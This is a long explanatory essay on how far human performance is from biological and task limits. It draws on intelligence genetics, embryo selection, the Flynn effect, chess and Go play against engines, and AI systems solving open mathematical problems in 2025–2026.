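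Some variants that raise intelligence may also be rare because they have harmful effects on other traits. *A population genetic interpretation of GWAS findings for human quantitative traits* (2017) models traits under stabilising selection, in which people at both extremes leave fewer descendants, and assumes that a variant affecting one trait often affects many others. If intelligence works this way, a genome with every variant that raises it would also have all of their harmful effects.

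In practice, breeders have changed some plants and animals surprisingly far. After more than 100 generations of selection in opposite directions, maize strains bred for high and low oil content differ by 32 of the original standard deviations, though each has moved less than that from the original plant. Progress has not stopped. Wild chickens lay about one egg a month, while farm hens lay nearly one a day. But thoroughbreds stopped getting faster despite equally determined selection. Farm hens also have brittle bones, partly because their eggshells use so much calcium, which would be a worrying precedent for breeding people for a single trait.

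Even a correct calculation would be hard to interpret, because an IQ score ranks people against one another and a score of 600 has no defined meaning. The genetic evidence makes it likely that human brains could be better than any that have existed so far, but it can't show how much better a person 20 SD above average would be at physics.

### Choosing among embryos

A couple using in vitro fertilisation could have the DNA of several embryos read and implant the one with the highest genetic score for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom (2014) estimated in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement* that choosing the best of ten embryos would add 11.5 IQ points on average. They expected the overall effect over the following 50 years to be significant but probably not drastic. Repeating the selection over several generations would add more, and eggs and sperm grown from stem cells could speed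 this up.

In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani and colleagues put the average gain with existing technology at only about 2.5 points. Most of the difference comes from how well a DNA test predicts intelligence. As a rough approximation,

gain from the best of ten = 1.54 × 15 × √(r²/2),

where 1.54 is the expected best of ten draws in SDs, 15 converts to IQ points, and r² is the share of the variation in IQ that the genetic score explains. The division by two is there because about half of the genetic variation lies between families, and a couple can choose only among their own embryos. Shulman and Bostrom's 11.5 points corresponds to a score that explains half of all variation. A score that explains 5 per cent gives about 3.7 points.

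Other estimates fall in between for the same reason. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* assumes that common genetic variants can explain 33 per cent of the variation in intelligence, and calculates an upper bound of 9 points. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* puts the accuracy of existing scores for IQ at 4.9 per cent. In its simulation of 100,000 families, selecting from ten embryos gains about 6 points, even with the best predictor that present methods could produce.

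The choice is also unreliable for any one family, which averages don't show. Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work* reports a check on height, which is easier to predict than IQ. The child with the highest genetic score for height was the tallest in 7 of 28 families, and in five families that child was shorter than the family's average. (In families of ten children, a random guess would be right in about three of the 28.) A review, *Foretelling the Future*, describes this kind of screening as experimental and notes that most of the data come from models. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis preimplantation genetic testing*, which examined breast cancer risk, advises against using the screening alone as a routine way to choose embryos, partly because genetic scores work less well within families.

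None of this measures the biological limit, because ten embryos from one couple contain a tiny sample of the possible genetic combinations, and a poor predictor can't find even the best of those. The low accuracy does count against Hsu's timetable, since in 2014 he expected researchers to be able to predict cognitive ability from DNA within ten years. But he also said they would need data from about a million people, and no study had tested the intelligence of that many.

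### A century of test scores

Average intelligence has changed for reasons other than genetics. Raw scores on IQ tests rose over the 20th century, by as much as 30 points in some cases, so test publishers have to keep resetting the average to 100. This rise is called the Flynn effect, after the researcher James Flynn. Genes can't have changed that much in three or four generations, so the typical person of 1900 must have scored below what the same genes would allow today.

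Hsu attributes much of the rise to better conditions. American adults in 1900 had averaged about seven years of school, and a quarter had four years or less. He compares the rise to the increase in height, which also depends strongly on genes but rose by almost 2 SD in Europe as nutrition improved. Flynn thought it was too crude to ask whether people had become more intelligent, because some skills had improved greatly and others hardly at all. People had become used to abstract and hypothetical questions, which their great-grandparents had less reason to think about.

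In some countries the rise has since reversed. Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) studied the test scores of Norwegian men born between 1962 and 1991 who were called up for military service. Scores rose up to the cohorts born in the mid-1970s and then fell. The rise and the fall both appeared between brothers born in different years, and were about as large as in the whole population. Because brothers have the same parents, something in the environment must have caused both changes, rather than immigration or less intelligent parents having more children.

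A ceiling could explain why scores stopped rising, but not why they fell. The Norwegian data therefore suggest that schooling, reading habits or some other condition can keep average scores below a level people have already reached. The data are much less informative about the best performers, because better schools and nutrition may have mainly raised the scores of people who had the worst of both. Hsu points out that Isaac Newton had far more exposure to ideas than a farm labourer of his time, and sees no reason to think that past geniuses were inferior to today's.

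### Ten bits per second

The speed of the brain is easier to measure than its intelligence. Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. Zheng and Meister counted only information expressed in a person's actions, so a twitch of a typist's finger isn't counted if it doesn't change the text.

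Typing is their simplest example. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, which at five characters a word is 10 keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, an estimate that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, based on how well people guess the next letter of a text. The typist therefore produces about 10 bits per second. The result is similar for people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. The cube has about 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> arrangements, so memorising one means taking in 65 bits. A champion memorises it in about five and a half seconds, or 12 bits per second.

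By the same estimate, the eyes and other senses take in about a billion bits per second, a hundred million times the 10 bits per second of human thought. At that slower rate, a person who lived to 100 and never slept would process about 4 gigabytes.

Critics object that the figure leaves out most of what the brain does. In *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025), Sauerbrei and Pruszynski point to the continuous, mostly unconscious control of movement. Someone carrying a full cup across a room makes constant small corrections in many muscles, and a count of deliberate choices misses nearly all of them. The figure also depends on what researchers treat as predictable. Coupé and colleagues estimated in 2019 that speech in 17 languages carries about 39 bits per second, but they predicted each syllable only from the one before. More context would make the syllables easier to predict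 and lower the rate.

The estimate seems sound for deliberate choices, but it doesn't measure the speed of the whole brain. As with mental multiplication, people are extremely far from the task limit but may be fairly close to the biological limit, because champions at very different tasks all perform within a small multiple of 10 bits per second. An ordinary typist at 40 words a minute already manages about 3. Throughput is also a poor measure of how good the choices are, since a mathematician who thinks for a month and writes down one correct line has produced almost no bits.

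### Between the village idiot and Einstein

Yudkowsky compares humans with animals to argue that the range of human intelligence is narrow. On his scale, a mouse and a chimpanzee are far apart, while a "village idiot" and Albert Einstein are almost at the same point. He thinks the gap between those two looks vast only because people mostly compare humans with one another. In his view, all human brains have nearly the same design, the best are just above the worst among all possible minds, and intelligence could extend far beyond Einstein's.

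AI Impacts, a project that studies the likely course of AI, argues in *The range of human intelligence* that the human range is wide compared with the space below it. It cites William Shockley's 1957 finding that the most productive scientists in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year's Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, a third of the entrants scored zero and one scored 100. Machines also took decades to go from beginner to champion level at several board games, which should have happened quickly if the human range were narrow. AI Impacts admits that skill and training may explain much of this variation. It also leaves open how far the possible range extends above humans, so even if Yudkowsky's diagram is wrong, it does not follow that Einstein is near the top.

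*Making or breaking a thinking machine* (Grace, 2015) disputes the inference that people with similar brains must have similar abilities. Grace, the founder of AI Impacts, imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look alike, though some can barely move. Fixing a slow car's broken fuel tank takes an afternoon, but designing an equally fast car from scratch may take two centuries. Harmful mutations appear in every generation, and natural selection removes them only gradually, so people would differ in intelligence even if the underlying design were very hard to improve. The gap between two people is therefore weak evidence of how hard it would be to build something better than either.

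Grace's argument fits Hsu's genetics fairly well. If most of the variants that affect intelligence are slightly harmful, a highly intelligent person has the ordinary human design with fewer faults. In Hsu's example, in which the average person carries 1,000 harmful variants, someone at +6 SD would still carry about 800. Fixing all of those might produce a remarkable mind without changing the basic design. We can't tell from variation among people whether a different design could do better still.

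A modest change in the brain apparently led from chimpanzees to humans who build cities and spacecraft, but that jump may be a bad guide to what a further improvement would bring. *How Smart Are Humans?*, a speculative essay on an internet forum, suggests that humans may be only somewhat more intelligent than other primates, say one and a half times, but also have complex language, which lets each generation build on what earlier ones learned. If language is something a species either has or lacks, a mind better than ours could not get the same gain by acquiring it again.

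This is a good objection to treating spaceflight as a measure of individual intelligence, because no human could reach space without inherited knowledge either. It is less convincing as an argument for a ceiling. One reply to the essay points out, much as Yudkowsky does, that human language is a slow and lossy way to pass on knowledge, so a mind that could copy its knowledge directly would have a further advantage of the same kind. Another reply says that communication happens in the brain and is part of intelligence, and that the two probably can't be separated. The essay's author accepts that copying would be a great advantage but counts it separately from the intelligence of each mind.

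The evidence from children raised without language can't settle the matter. Genie, whose father kept her isolated until she was 13, never fully acquired a first language. When she was 14, researchers estimated her mental age at between five and eight. But she had also been severely abused and had little stimulation of any kind, so nobody can tell how much of the damage came from the lack of language. A more direct experiment would be to give orangutans language, leave the rest of their minds unchanged, and see what they built over thousands of years.

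## Chess and Go: how far the champions were from perfect play

Intelligence has no agreed scale above the human range, but skill at chess and Go does. Both games are finite and have no chance or hidden information, so every position has a correct result and at least one move that secures it. Perfect play is therefore a definite task limit. Nobody has computed it for either game, because there are too many positions. But programs now beat every human, so the best human is at least as far from perfect play as from the best program.

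### Three or four stones from God

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who controls more of the board wins. A weaker player can begin with extra stones on the board, so players commonly measure skill gaps in stones.

Long before computers played Go well, professionals speculated about how many handicap stones they would need against God, meaning a perfect player. In his book *EZ-GO*, Bruce Wilcox wrote that most estimates put God three ranks above the top professionals, and that one professional reportedly wouldn't bet his life on a game with fewer than four stones. BobMyers (2005) quoted the passage in a forum post, in *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength*. On another forum, in *Human level far below the optimum*, hyperpape recalled a top professional saying that he could play God with three stones. Another member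 thought this was Otake Hideo, a leading Japanese player. These remarks are second-hand but roughly agree.

BobMyers also tried to calculate how far professionals were from perfect play. He assumed that professionals who review a lost game find a clear winning line half the time. A player who never missed those lines would win 75 per cent of games against an otherwise equal opponent instead of 50, an advantage he took to be about 1.5 stones. He then guessed that a perfect player's advantage would be three times as large, or 4.5 stones. Another member, who had watched many professional reviews on Japanese television, doubted that reviewers found winning lines that often, because the opponent could usually have played better too.

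AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of his generation, 4–1 in 2016. It beat Ke Jie of China 3–0 the following year. None of these games used a handicap, so they showed that the program was better but not how many stones better.

A match in July 2026 gives a more direct measurement. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone handicap against the open-source program KataGo and won two of three games, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). The two stones put him about 18.5 points ahead at the start. The difference between that lead and the final margin is the number of points he lost to KataGo during each game.

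| Game | Result | Points Shin lost during the game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shin resigned when about 28.8 points behind | 47 |
| 2 | Shin won by 4.5 points | 14 |
| 3 | Shin won by 11.5 points | 7 |

In the third game he lost about one point for every 16 moves he made. He probably gave up some of those points for safety, since a player who is ahead can choose simple moves over the best ones and still win.

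Two stones may be slightly too few for Shin Jin-seo against KataGo. Before the match he told Son that three stones would give him the advantage, according to *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*. He had never beaten a program of similar strength with two stones in practice, according to International Business Times Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*, and even after winning he wasn't confident he could do so consistently. Other professionals need more stones. KataGo had won almost every practice game at two stones, few professionals held out with three, and some lost with four, according to Segye Ilbo's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*.

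The conditions also favoured Shin. According to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns. KataGo may also be well short of perfect play.

Go professionals knew they were a long way from perfect play, and their old guesses of how far look fairly good, if somewhat optimistic. The best human is now between two and three stones below a very strong program, and the champions of 2015 were probably further behind, because they had never trained with one. The guess that a champion would need a three-stone handicap against a perfect player now seems too low, and four stones may be too low as well.

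### Ratings, errors and missing pawns

Chess players have three ways to estimate the same distance. The most familiar is the Elo rating, which players gain or lose according to their results. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−D/400</sup>).

A lead of 100 rating points gives an expected score of 64 per cent, and a lead of 400 gives 91 per cent. Magnus Carlsen reached 2882 in 2014, the highest rating any human has had. The best programs are rated around 3600, and a gap of about 700 points implies that a program would score about 98 per cent against him. This figure is approximate because programs' ratings come from games against other programs, so the two scales may not match.

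Another method examines players' moves rather than their results. A chess program, or engine, evaluates positions in pawns, so it can estimate how much each human move loses compared with the best one. In 2011, Kenneth Regan and Guy Haworth used these estimates to rate players. They fitted two numbers to the moves of players at each Elo level, one for how well the players distinguish between moves of nearly equal value and one for how reliably they avoid large mistakes. With these numbers, they could estimate a rating from someone's moves alone, which they called an intrinsic rating.

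The remaining method is a material handicap, in which the engine starts without some of its pieces. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* says that humans could win with a one-pawn handicap when machines first overtook them, but now need 2.4 pawns. The essay rounds this up to three pawns, treats that as the minimum distance between humans and perfect play, and uses it to guess at the limit of forecasting.

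It gives no source for the 2.4, and the results of handicap matches don't support a single number. In 2016 Hikaru Nakamura, then one of the world's best players, played four games against the engine Komodo in which he had various head starts, including an extra pawn. He drew three and lost one. In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 when it started without a knight, which is worth about three pawns. Those two matches fit a figure between one pawn and three. Since then, versions of the engine Leela Chess Zero trained for handicap games have beaten grandmasters despite starting without a knight, though at fast time limits. So the handicap that makes a match fair depends on how much time the human has and whether the engine was trained for handicap games, and 2.4 pawns is too low for at least some fast games.

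### Why the measures disagree

Ratings depend on how often games are drawn. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play. If so, a player who could draw nine games out of ten against a perfect opponent and lose the other would score 45 per cent, and would be rated only 35 points below perfect play. Hyperpape remembered a similar argument that the growing share of draws among top players shows that ratings have little room left to rise.

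Go normally has no draws, because one side receives an extra half point. A player who lost every game to a perfect opponent by half a point would be almost perfect in points, but the rating gap between them would have no limit. Someone else in the same discussion suggested that a player might be more than 1,000 rating points below perfect play even if a perfect opponent could not give them a one-stone handicap and still win. At a gap of 1,000 points, the weaker player wins about one game in 300. Shin's third game is an example of how small losses in points can matter. He lost only seven points over 221 moves, but in an even game against KataGo that would probably have cost him the win.

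A player's average error depends on how difficult the positions are. In 2006 Matej Guid and Ivan Bratko used a chess engine to compare world champions, and José Raúl Capablanca, who held the title in the 1920s, had the smallest average error. But he liked simple positions, in which good moves are easier to find. A player who creates complications may make larger errors and still win more often, because the opponent's errors are even larger.

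The handicap a stronger player can give depends on how well that player sets problems for the weaker one. An engine that assumes perfect replies rates confusing and simple positions about the same when both are lost, so it may exchange pieces and lose without making the game difficult. Shin told reporters that KataGo similarly doesn't take desperate risks when it is behind. A program trained to exploit human weaknesses might well have beaten him while giving him two stones, but such a win would show more about those weaknesses than about how far people are from perfect play.

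Despite these problems, all three methods put the top players well below the best machines. The gap is enormous when measured by rating but amounts to less than a rook when measured by material.

### What people managed by themselves

Regan and Haworth compared players from the late 1970s, the early 1990s and the late 2000s, and found that players with the same rating made moves of about the same quality in each period. This suggests that ratings have not inflated, so a higher rating means better chess. Bobby Fischer reached 2785 in 1972, 97 points below Carlsen's peak. By the formula, Carlsen at his best would have scored about 64 per cent against Fischer at his best. In the 42 years between the two peaks, the top human rating rose by about an eighth of the gap between Fischer and today's engines, with help from computers in the later years.

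Fischer was unusually far ahead of his rivals. Over the same period, the second-ranked player's rating rose more than the top player's, from 2660 to 2815. A larger talent pool would narrow the gap between them in this way.

In 2020 Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners used an engine to check the moves in more than 24,000 games played between 1890 and 2014. The standard of play rose over that period, including in decades when no program could challenge a master. The improvement in those decades must have had causes other than computers, such as more players, more time for study, and a growing literature on openings and endgames. These causes are hard to separate because they all grew together.

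In professional Go, by contrast, Minkyu Shin and colleagues reported in 2023 that the quality of decisions had changed little for more than six decades and then rose clearly once programs had overtaken humans. They examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. For each move, a program stronger than any human estimated the chance of winning after the professional's choice and after its own. The smaller the difference, the better the decision. Professionals also began to play more moves that nobody had tried before, and these became associated with better decisions.

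The standard of human Go had barely moved in the years before 2015, but players had not reached a biological limit, because AlphaGo ended the plateau. A simpler explanation is that players had been learning from one another and shared the same mistaken beliefs about which moves were good. In 2015 the plateau would still have looked like good evidence of a ceiling, since thousands of people had devoted their lives to Go and strong professional systems in Korea and China had widened the talent pool.

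### Whether the champions really learned

A player can improve by memorising a program's moves without understanding them, and Shin's match against KataGo involved both memory and understanding. In the first game KataGo's second move was so unusual that, in Shin's words, it made "all of my preparation over the past month useless". He thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point, but he never recovered. In the second game he relied mostly on memory, at least at the beginning, steering into a known sequence of more than 50 moves that settled a quarter of the board before KataGo could complicate it. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*, players learned such sequences from AI, and one wrong move can ruin a position.

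His third game is better evidence of skill. On his first move, Shin abandoned a line he knew gave him a high chance of winning because he wanted to try something new, he told Kyunghyang Shinmun (*2분25초나 걸린 ‘신’의 첫수, 최강 카타고 허를 찔렀다···인간의 ‘자유의지’ AI의 완벽함 깨*). He then played his most accurate game of the series. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the match, thought even three stones would have been difficult without the past ten years of learning from AI. If he is right, the best humans have gained something like a stone since 2016. But this is one expert's impression, and Shin may be more talented than earlier players.

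In a 2025 study, Schut and colleagues tested learning more directly in chess. They searched the internal workings of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, for patterns that influence its choice of moves. They kept patterns that another AI system could learn from examples and that seemed to be missing from human games. Four top grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated these patterns. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to some positions, and all four did better when they tried new ones.

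This experiment was small and had no comparison group that practised without seeing the solutions. The researchers also counted a move as right when it matched AlphaZero's choice, so the grandmasters may have learned to predict AlphaZero without becoming stronger in tournaments. Still, the participants were among the best players alive and had spent years studying with engines, so it is notable that they learned anything from a short lesson.

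Together with the Go data, this makes it very likely that the champions of the early 2010s were below the biological limit, with brains that could support better play than anyone had shown them. It is much less clear how much of the remaining gap people could close. After ten years of practice with superhuman programs, the best Go player is still at least two stones behind them, and a chess grandmaster still has almost no chance in an even game against a good engine. Some of that gap may consist of ideas that no one has yet extracted or explained. The rest probably requires more calculation than a human brain can do.

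### Do games only reward fast calculation?

Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute treats chess as an exception, would attribute most of the gap between champions and perfect play to calculation. If machines win only because they calculate quickly, that gap is weak evidence of a similar one in tasks that depend on judgement.

The history of chess programs partly supports them. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined some 200 million positions a second. But *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, an essay from Am I Stronger Yet?, points out that even with 480 custom chips it won only narrowly, with two wins, one loss and three draws. By the early 2010s, engines that evaluated positions with conventional, hand-written rules were already far better than any human. Neural networks later made engines stronger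 still by evaluating positions more accurately. The essay concludes that chess combines judgement, which people are reasonably good at, with exploring thousands of lines, which they are bad at.

KataGo reportedly considers about 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, or 1,300 a second. That is far more than any human can manage, but less than a hundred-thousandth of Deep Blue's rate. Speed alone therefore can't explain why programs like KataGo are superhuman at Go, which has many more possible moves than chess.

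A cleaner test is to stop a program from looking ahead at all. In 2017 DeepMind measured AlphaGo Zero, a version that learned only by playing against itself, on its own rating scale. With search it scored 5185. Without search, choosing each move directly from its network's output, it scored 3055, close to the version that beat Fan Hui and nearly 700 points below the version that beat Lee Sedol. In chess, Ruoss and colleagues trained a network in 2024 that picks moves without search. It was rated 2895 in fast online games against humans, which is grandmaster level, although online ratings tend to be higher than official ones.

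A program can reach roughly professional strength on judgement alone, but so far it has also needed some search to be clearly superhuman. Better judgement also makes the same amount of search more effective. Running on far fewer chips, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. Machines therefore don't dominate these games merely because they are fast, but their judgement did come from an enormous amount of calculation. Before that match, AlphaGo Zero had played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. A human playing one game an hour without sleep would need about 560 years to play as many. The chess network learned from positions that a conventional engine had already searched and scored.

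Narayanan and Kapoor make a stronger point about how games differ from other tasks. A program can play millions of games at almost no cost, but a self-driving car has to practise on roads where mistakes kill people, so a similar cycle of improvement took more than two decades. This is a good reason to expect slower progress outside games, but not to expect less room for improvement. The difficulty of practice delays the discovery of better methods without affecting whether they exist. Astral Codex Ten draws the same distinction in response to readers who object that chess is unusually easy for AI. In Go, for example, better moves were available throughout the six decades in which professionals barely improved.

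## Mathematical research: talent, accumulated knowledge and machine proofs

Mathematics, unlike chess and Go, has no known task limit. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that nobody can prove or disprove from those axioms, so no mathematician or machine will settle every question. But his theorem doesn't show how many of today's open problems are out of reach. Chance sets no limit either, since a correct proof stays correct. Mathematicians could be limited by a shortage of talented colleagues, the time it takes to learn what others already know, or the human brain.

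### Olympiad contestants from rich and poor countries

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest in which secondary-school students, up to six from each country, try to solve six problems worth seven points each. Everyone faces the same problems, so teenagers from very different countries can be compared directly by their scores. Agarwal and Gaule (2020), in *Invisible Geniuses*, followed all 4,710 people who competed between 1981 and 2000. They used public databases to find who had earned a PhD in mathematics and how much each person had published by 2015.

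The scores predicted later careers well. Each extra point was associated with a one percentage point higher chance of a PhD and 2.6 per cent more publications. Gold medallists who went on to a PhD in mathematics were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in the subject, as PhD graduates of ten leading departments. Even among teenagers this able, small differences in score were associated with sizeable differences in achievement, so there is no sign that extra talent stops mattering near the top.

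Agarwal and Gaule then compared contestants from richer and poorer countries who had the same score. The first row of the table gives the averages for high-income countries, and the other rows give those averages minus the estimated gap at equal scores.

| Country's income | PhD in mathematics | PhD from a top-ten department | Works in university mathematics (medallists only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 26% | 8.0% | 26% |
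| Upper middle | 22% | 5.5% | 26% |
| Lower middle | 16% | 5.8% | 21% |
| Low | 11% | 4.9% | 15% |

They also report that contestants from low-income countries produced 34 per cent fewer publications and received 56 per cent fewer citations. These percentages are approximate because they are differences in the logarithm of the count plus one, and an exact conversion gives about 29 and 43 per cent. Many contestants also never published anything in mathematics, which makes these gaps harder to interpret than the gap in PhDs.

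Poorer countries tend to have weaker universities, and someone short of money may need a better-paid career. But contestants from these countries may also have trained harder for the Olympiad, in which case they would be less talented than contestants from richer countries with the same scores, or they may have wanted a medal mainly to get into a good university. Agarwal and Gaule can't separate these explanations. They found no evidence that medallists from low-income countries were more likely to work in other academic subjects or in visible jobs in industry.

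If Olympiad contestants from low- and middle-income countries had published as much as those from rich countries, the whole group would have published roughly 10 per cent more. The loss is probably much larger among people who never reach the Olympiad. High-income countries have about 15 per cent of the world's population but won 64 per cent of the gold medals. If the rest of the world produced gold medallists at the same rate per head, there would be more than four times as many. That comparison overstates the loss, because China can send no more contestants than Luxembourg, so the medals undercount the talent that large countries already find.

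Statistically, quadrupling the talent pool would raise the expected ability of the best mathematician by only about a quarter of a standard deviation. But mathematics has thousands of open problems, and different people solve different ones, so the number of very able people matters as well as the ability of the best one. The Olympiad data suggest that the profession as a whole achieves much less than human brains could, even if its best members are nearly as able at mathematics as anyone alive.

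### The burden of knowledge

Everyone who enters mathematics has to learn what earlier mathematicians discovered. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge in a 2009 paper. As knowledge accumulates, researchers must study for longer, specialise more narrowly or rely on colleagues who know the rest. Jones found signs of all three among American inventors, who over time were older when they got their first patent, changed fields less often and worked in larger teams. A researcher whose career ends at 65 loses an eighth of their productive years if they reach the frontier at 30 instead of 25.

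*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2020) measures research productivity as the growth rate of whatever the research improves, divided by the number of researchers. The density of computer chips has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, but a doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then. Research productivity in this field has therefore fallen by 7 per cent a year over about four decades, the rate that Conversable Economist (2020) quotes from the paper. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity halves every 13 years, according to Warsh in *The great productivity stagnation*.

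The size of the decline depends on how one measures output. If density doubles 20 times, the last doubling adds about 500,000 times as many transistors to a chip of the same size as the first did. Counted in transistors, each researcher's output is now far higher than in the 1970s. *Draft for comment*, an essay on this research, accepts that ideas get harder to find but argues that this alone doesn't imply stagnation. Growth can continue if the number of researchers keeps rising fast enough.

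Mathematics has no comparable unit of output, so we can only guess that research productivity has fallen there too. If it has, the cause could be a ceiling on human learning, since people learn no faster than their grandparents did and each generation has more to learn. The task may also have become harder because mathematicians proved the easier theorems first, which would slow down any mind. Growth in the number of researchers could also lower average productivity, because a field that grows eighteenfold probably recruits some less able people, and several teams may waste effort on the same result.

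One way to tell these explanations apart would be to give the open problems to a researcher who had read all the literature. Such a researcher should quickly solve many old problems if the burden of knowledge was the main obstacle, but few if the problems themselves had become too hard. AI systems now come fairly close to this, since their training covers much more of the literature than any person could read.

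### Neglected problems and hard ones

A problem can stay open for decades because it is hard or because hardly anyone has tried it. If each serious attempt by a good mathematician has an independent 10 per cent chance of success, the problem has an 81 per cent chance of still being open after two attempts, but only about a 0.5 per cent chance after fifty. A problem that is still open after fifty attempts is therefore probably much harder than the 10 per cent figure implies. If a machine solves a problem that two people had tried, it may show only that mathematicians had been working on other things, whereas solving one that fifty had tried is evidence of a limit to their skill, though weaker evidence if they all tried the same methods.

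The first widely publicised claim turned out to involve no new mathematics. Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In October 2025 a manager at OpenAI claimed that its model GPT-5 had solved ten of the unsolved ones. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports Bloom's reply that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. Bloom had missed these papers even though he kept the list, which illustrates the burden of knowledge.

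AI systems then began to produce solutions that nobody had published. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that at first many of these solved obscure problems with straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. Another early success was a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had failed to prove it then and in several later attempts, according to Human Progress. It came from a collection of open problems run by the research institute Epoch AI. Brian had rated it only moderately interesting, and few people had tried to prove it.

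Epoch AI also has a benchmark, FrontierMath, made up of problems whose writers already know the answers. Its hardest part, Tier 4, is research-level mathematics. The best score on Tier 4 was about 5 per cent in July 2025, and in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores are not quite comparable, because Epoch AI released a corrected set in June 2026 after finding errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. A near-perfect score also doesn't show that a machine is better at mathematics than the people who wrote the problems, although no single person could answer so many across so many specialities.

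Stronger evidence came in 2026 from problems that many people had failed to solve. In May, OpenAI announced that an AI system had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge published a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, which he said he had found with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Thomas Bloom describes the solution of the unit distance problem and two other famous Erdős problems as a watershed.

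Such announcements don't show how often the machines fail. In August OpenAI published ten results, each costing less than $2,000, on problems where it said there had been no progress on the main result for at least a decade. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company hadn't said how many times it had spent $2,000 and found nothing.

### Sixty-eight problems chosen in advance

Adamczewski and Bloom designed their test to avoid this bias. Thomas Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his site. He looked for conjectures difficult and important enough for a human solution to merit a paper in a high-level journal. Most had received a great deal of attention over several decades. Five AI models each had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. They had to write a complete proof or disproof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

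GPT-6 Astra settled two of the 68 conjectures, and the other four models settled none. With repeated attempts and larger budgets, it settled three more. Another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining conjectures failed. The whole effort cost more than $220,000. The tests may understate the model's ability, since it could find a correct argument but be unable to write it in Lean within the budget.

One of the three later successes concerned the oldest problem on the list. Every selection from the whole numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 has a different total. The same is true of 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is only 7. In 1931 Erdős asked how small the largest of n such numbers can be. He conjectured that it can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2<sup>n</sup>. The best construction before 2026 had brought the fraction down to about 0.22. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction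 can be arbitrarily small if n is large enough. It succeeded in two of four attempts, and those two cost $405 and $1,384.

Astra found another result in all six attempts, once for $47. Erdős and two colleagues had asked about networks that are almost two-colourable, meaning that after removing a few links one can colour the points with two colours so that no linked points match. They suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however few links one had to remove from each finite part. Astra proved instead that three colours are always enough if the number of removed links grows slowly enough with the size of the part. The proof is elementary and builds up the colouring in stages.

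Both results are disproofs, as are the unit distance result and the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Mathematicians who believe a conjecture have less reason to spend years trying to refute it, so some of these problems may have stayed open because experts shared a mistaken belief, as Go professionals did before AlphaGo. But that can't be the whole explanation, since Astra also proved three of the conjectures, including the Erdős–Sós conjecture, a well-known claim about which patterns a network with enough links must contain.

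By 29 October 2026, people or machines had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single release by OpenAI.

### Checking hundreds of proofs at once

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model and grouped them into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. If each family answers one problem, the model produced a publishable result for about one problem in eleven.

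The collection includes claims about some of the best-known open questions. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in theoretical computer science, a solution to an operator algebra problem open since the 1940s, and a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Other mathematicians had not confirmed these claims when OpenAI published them, and the independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the release did not endorse them.

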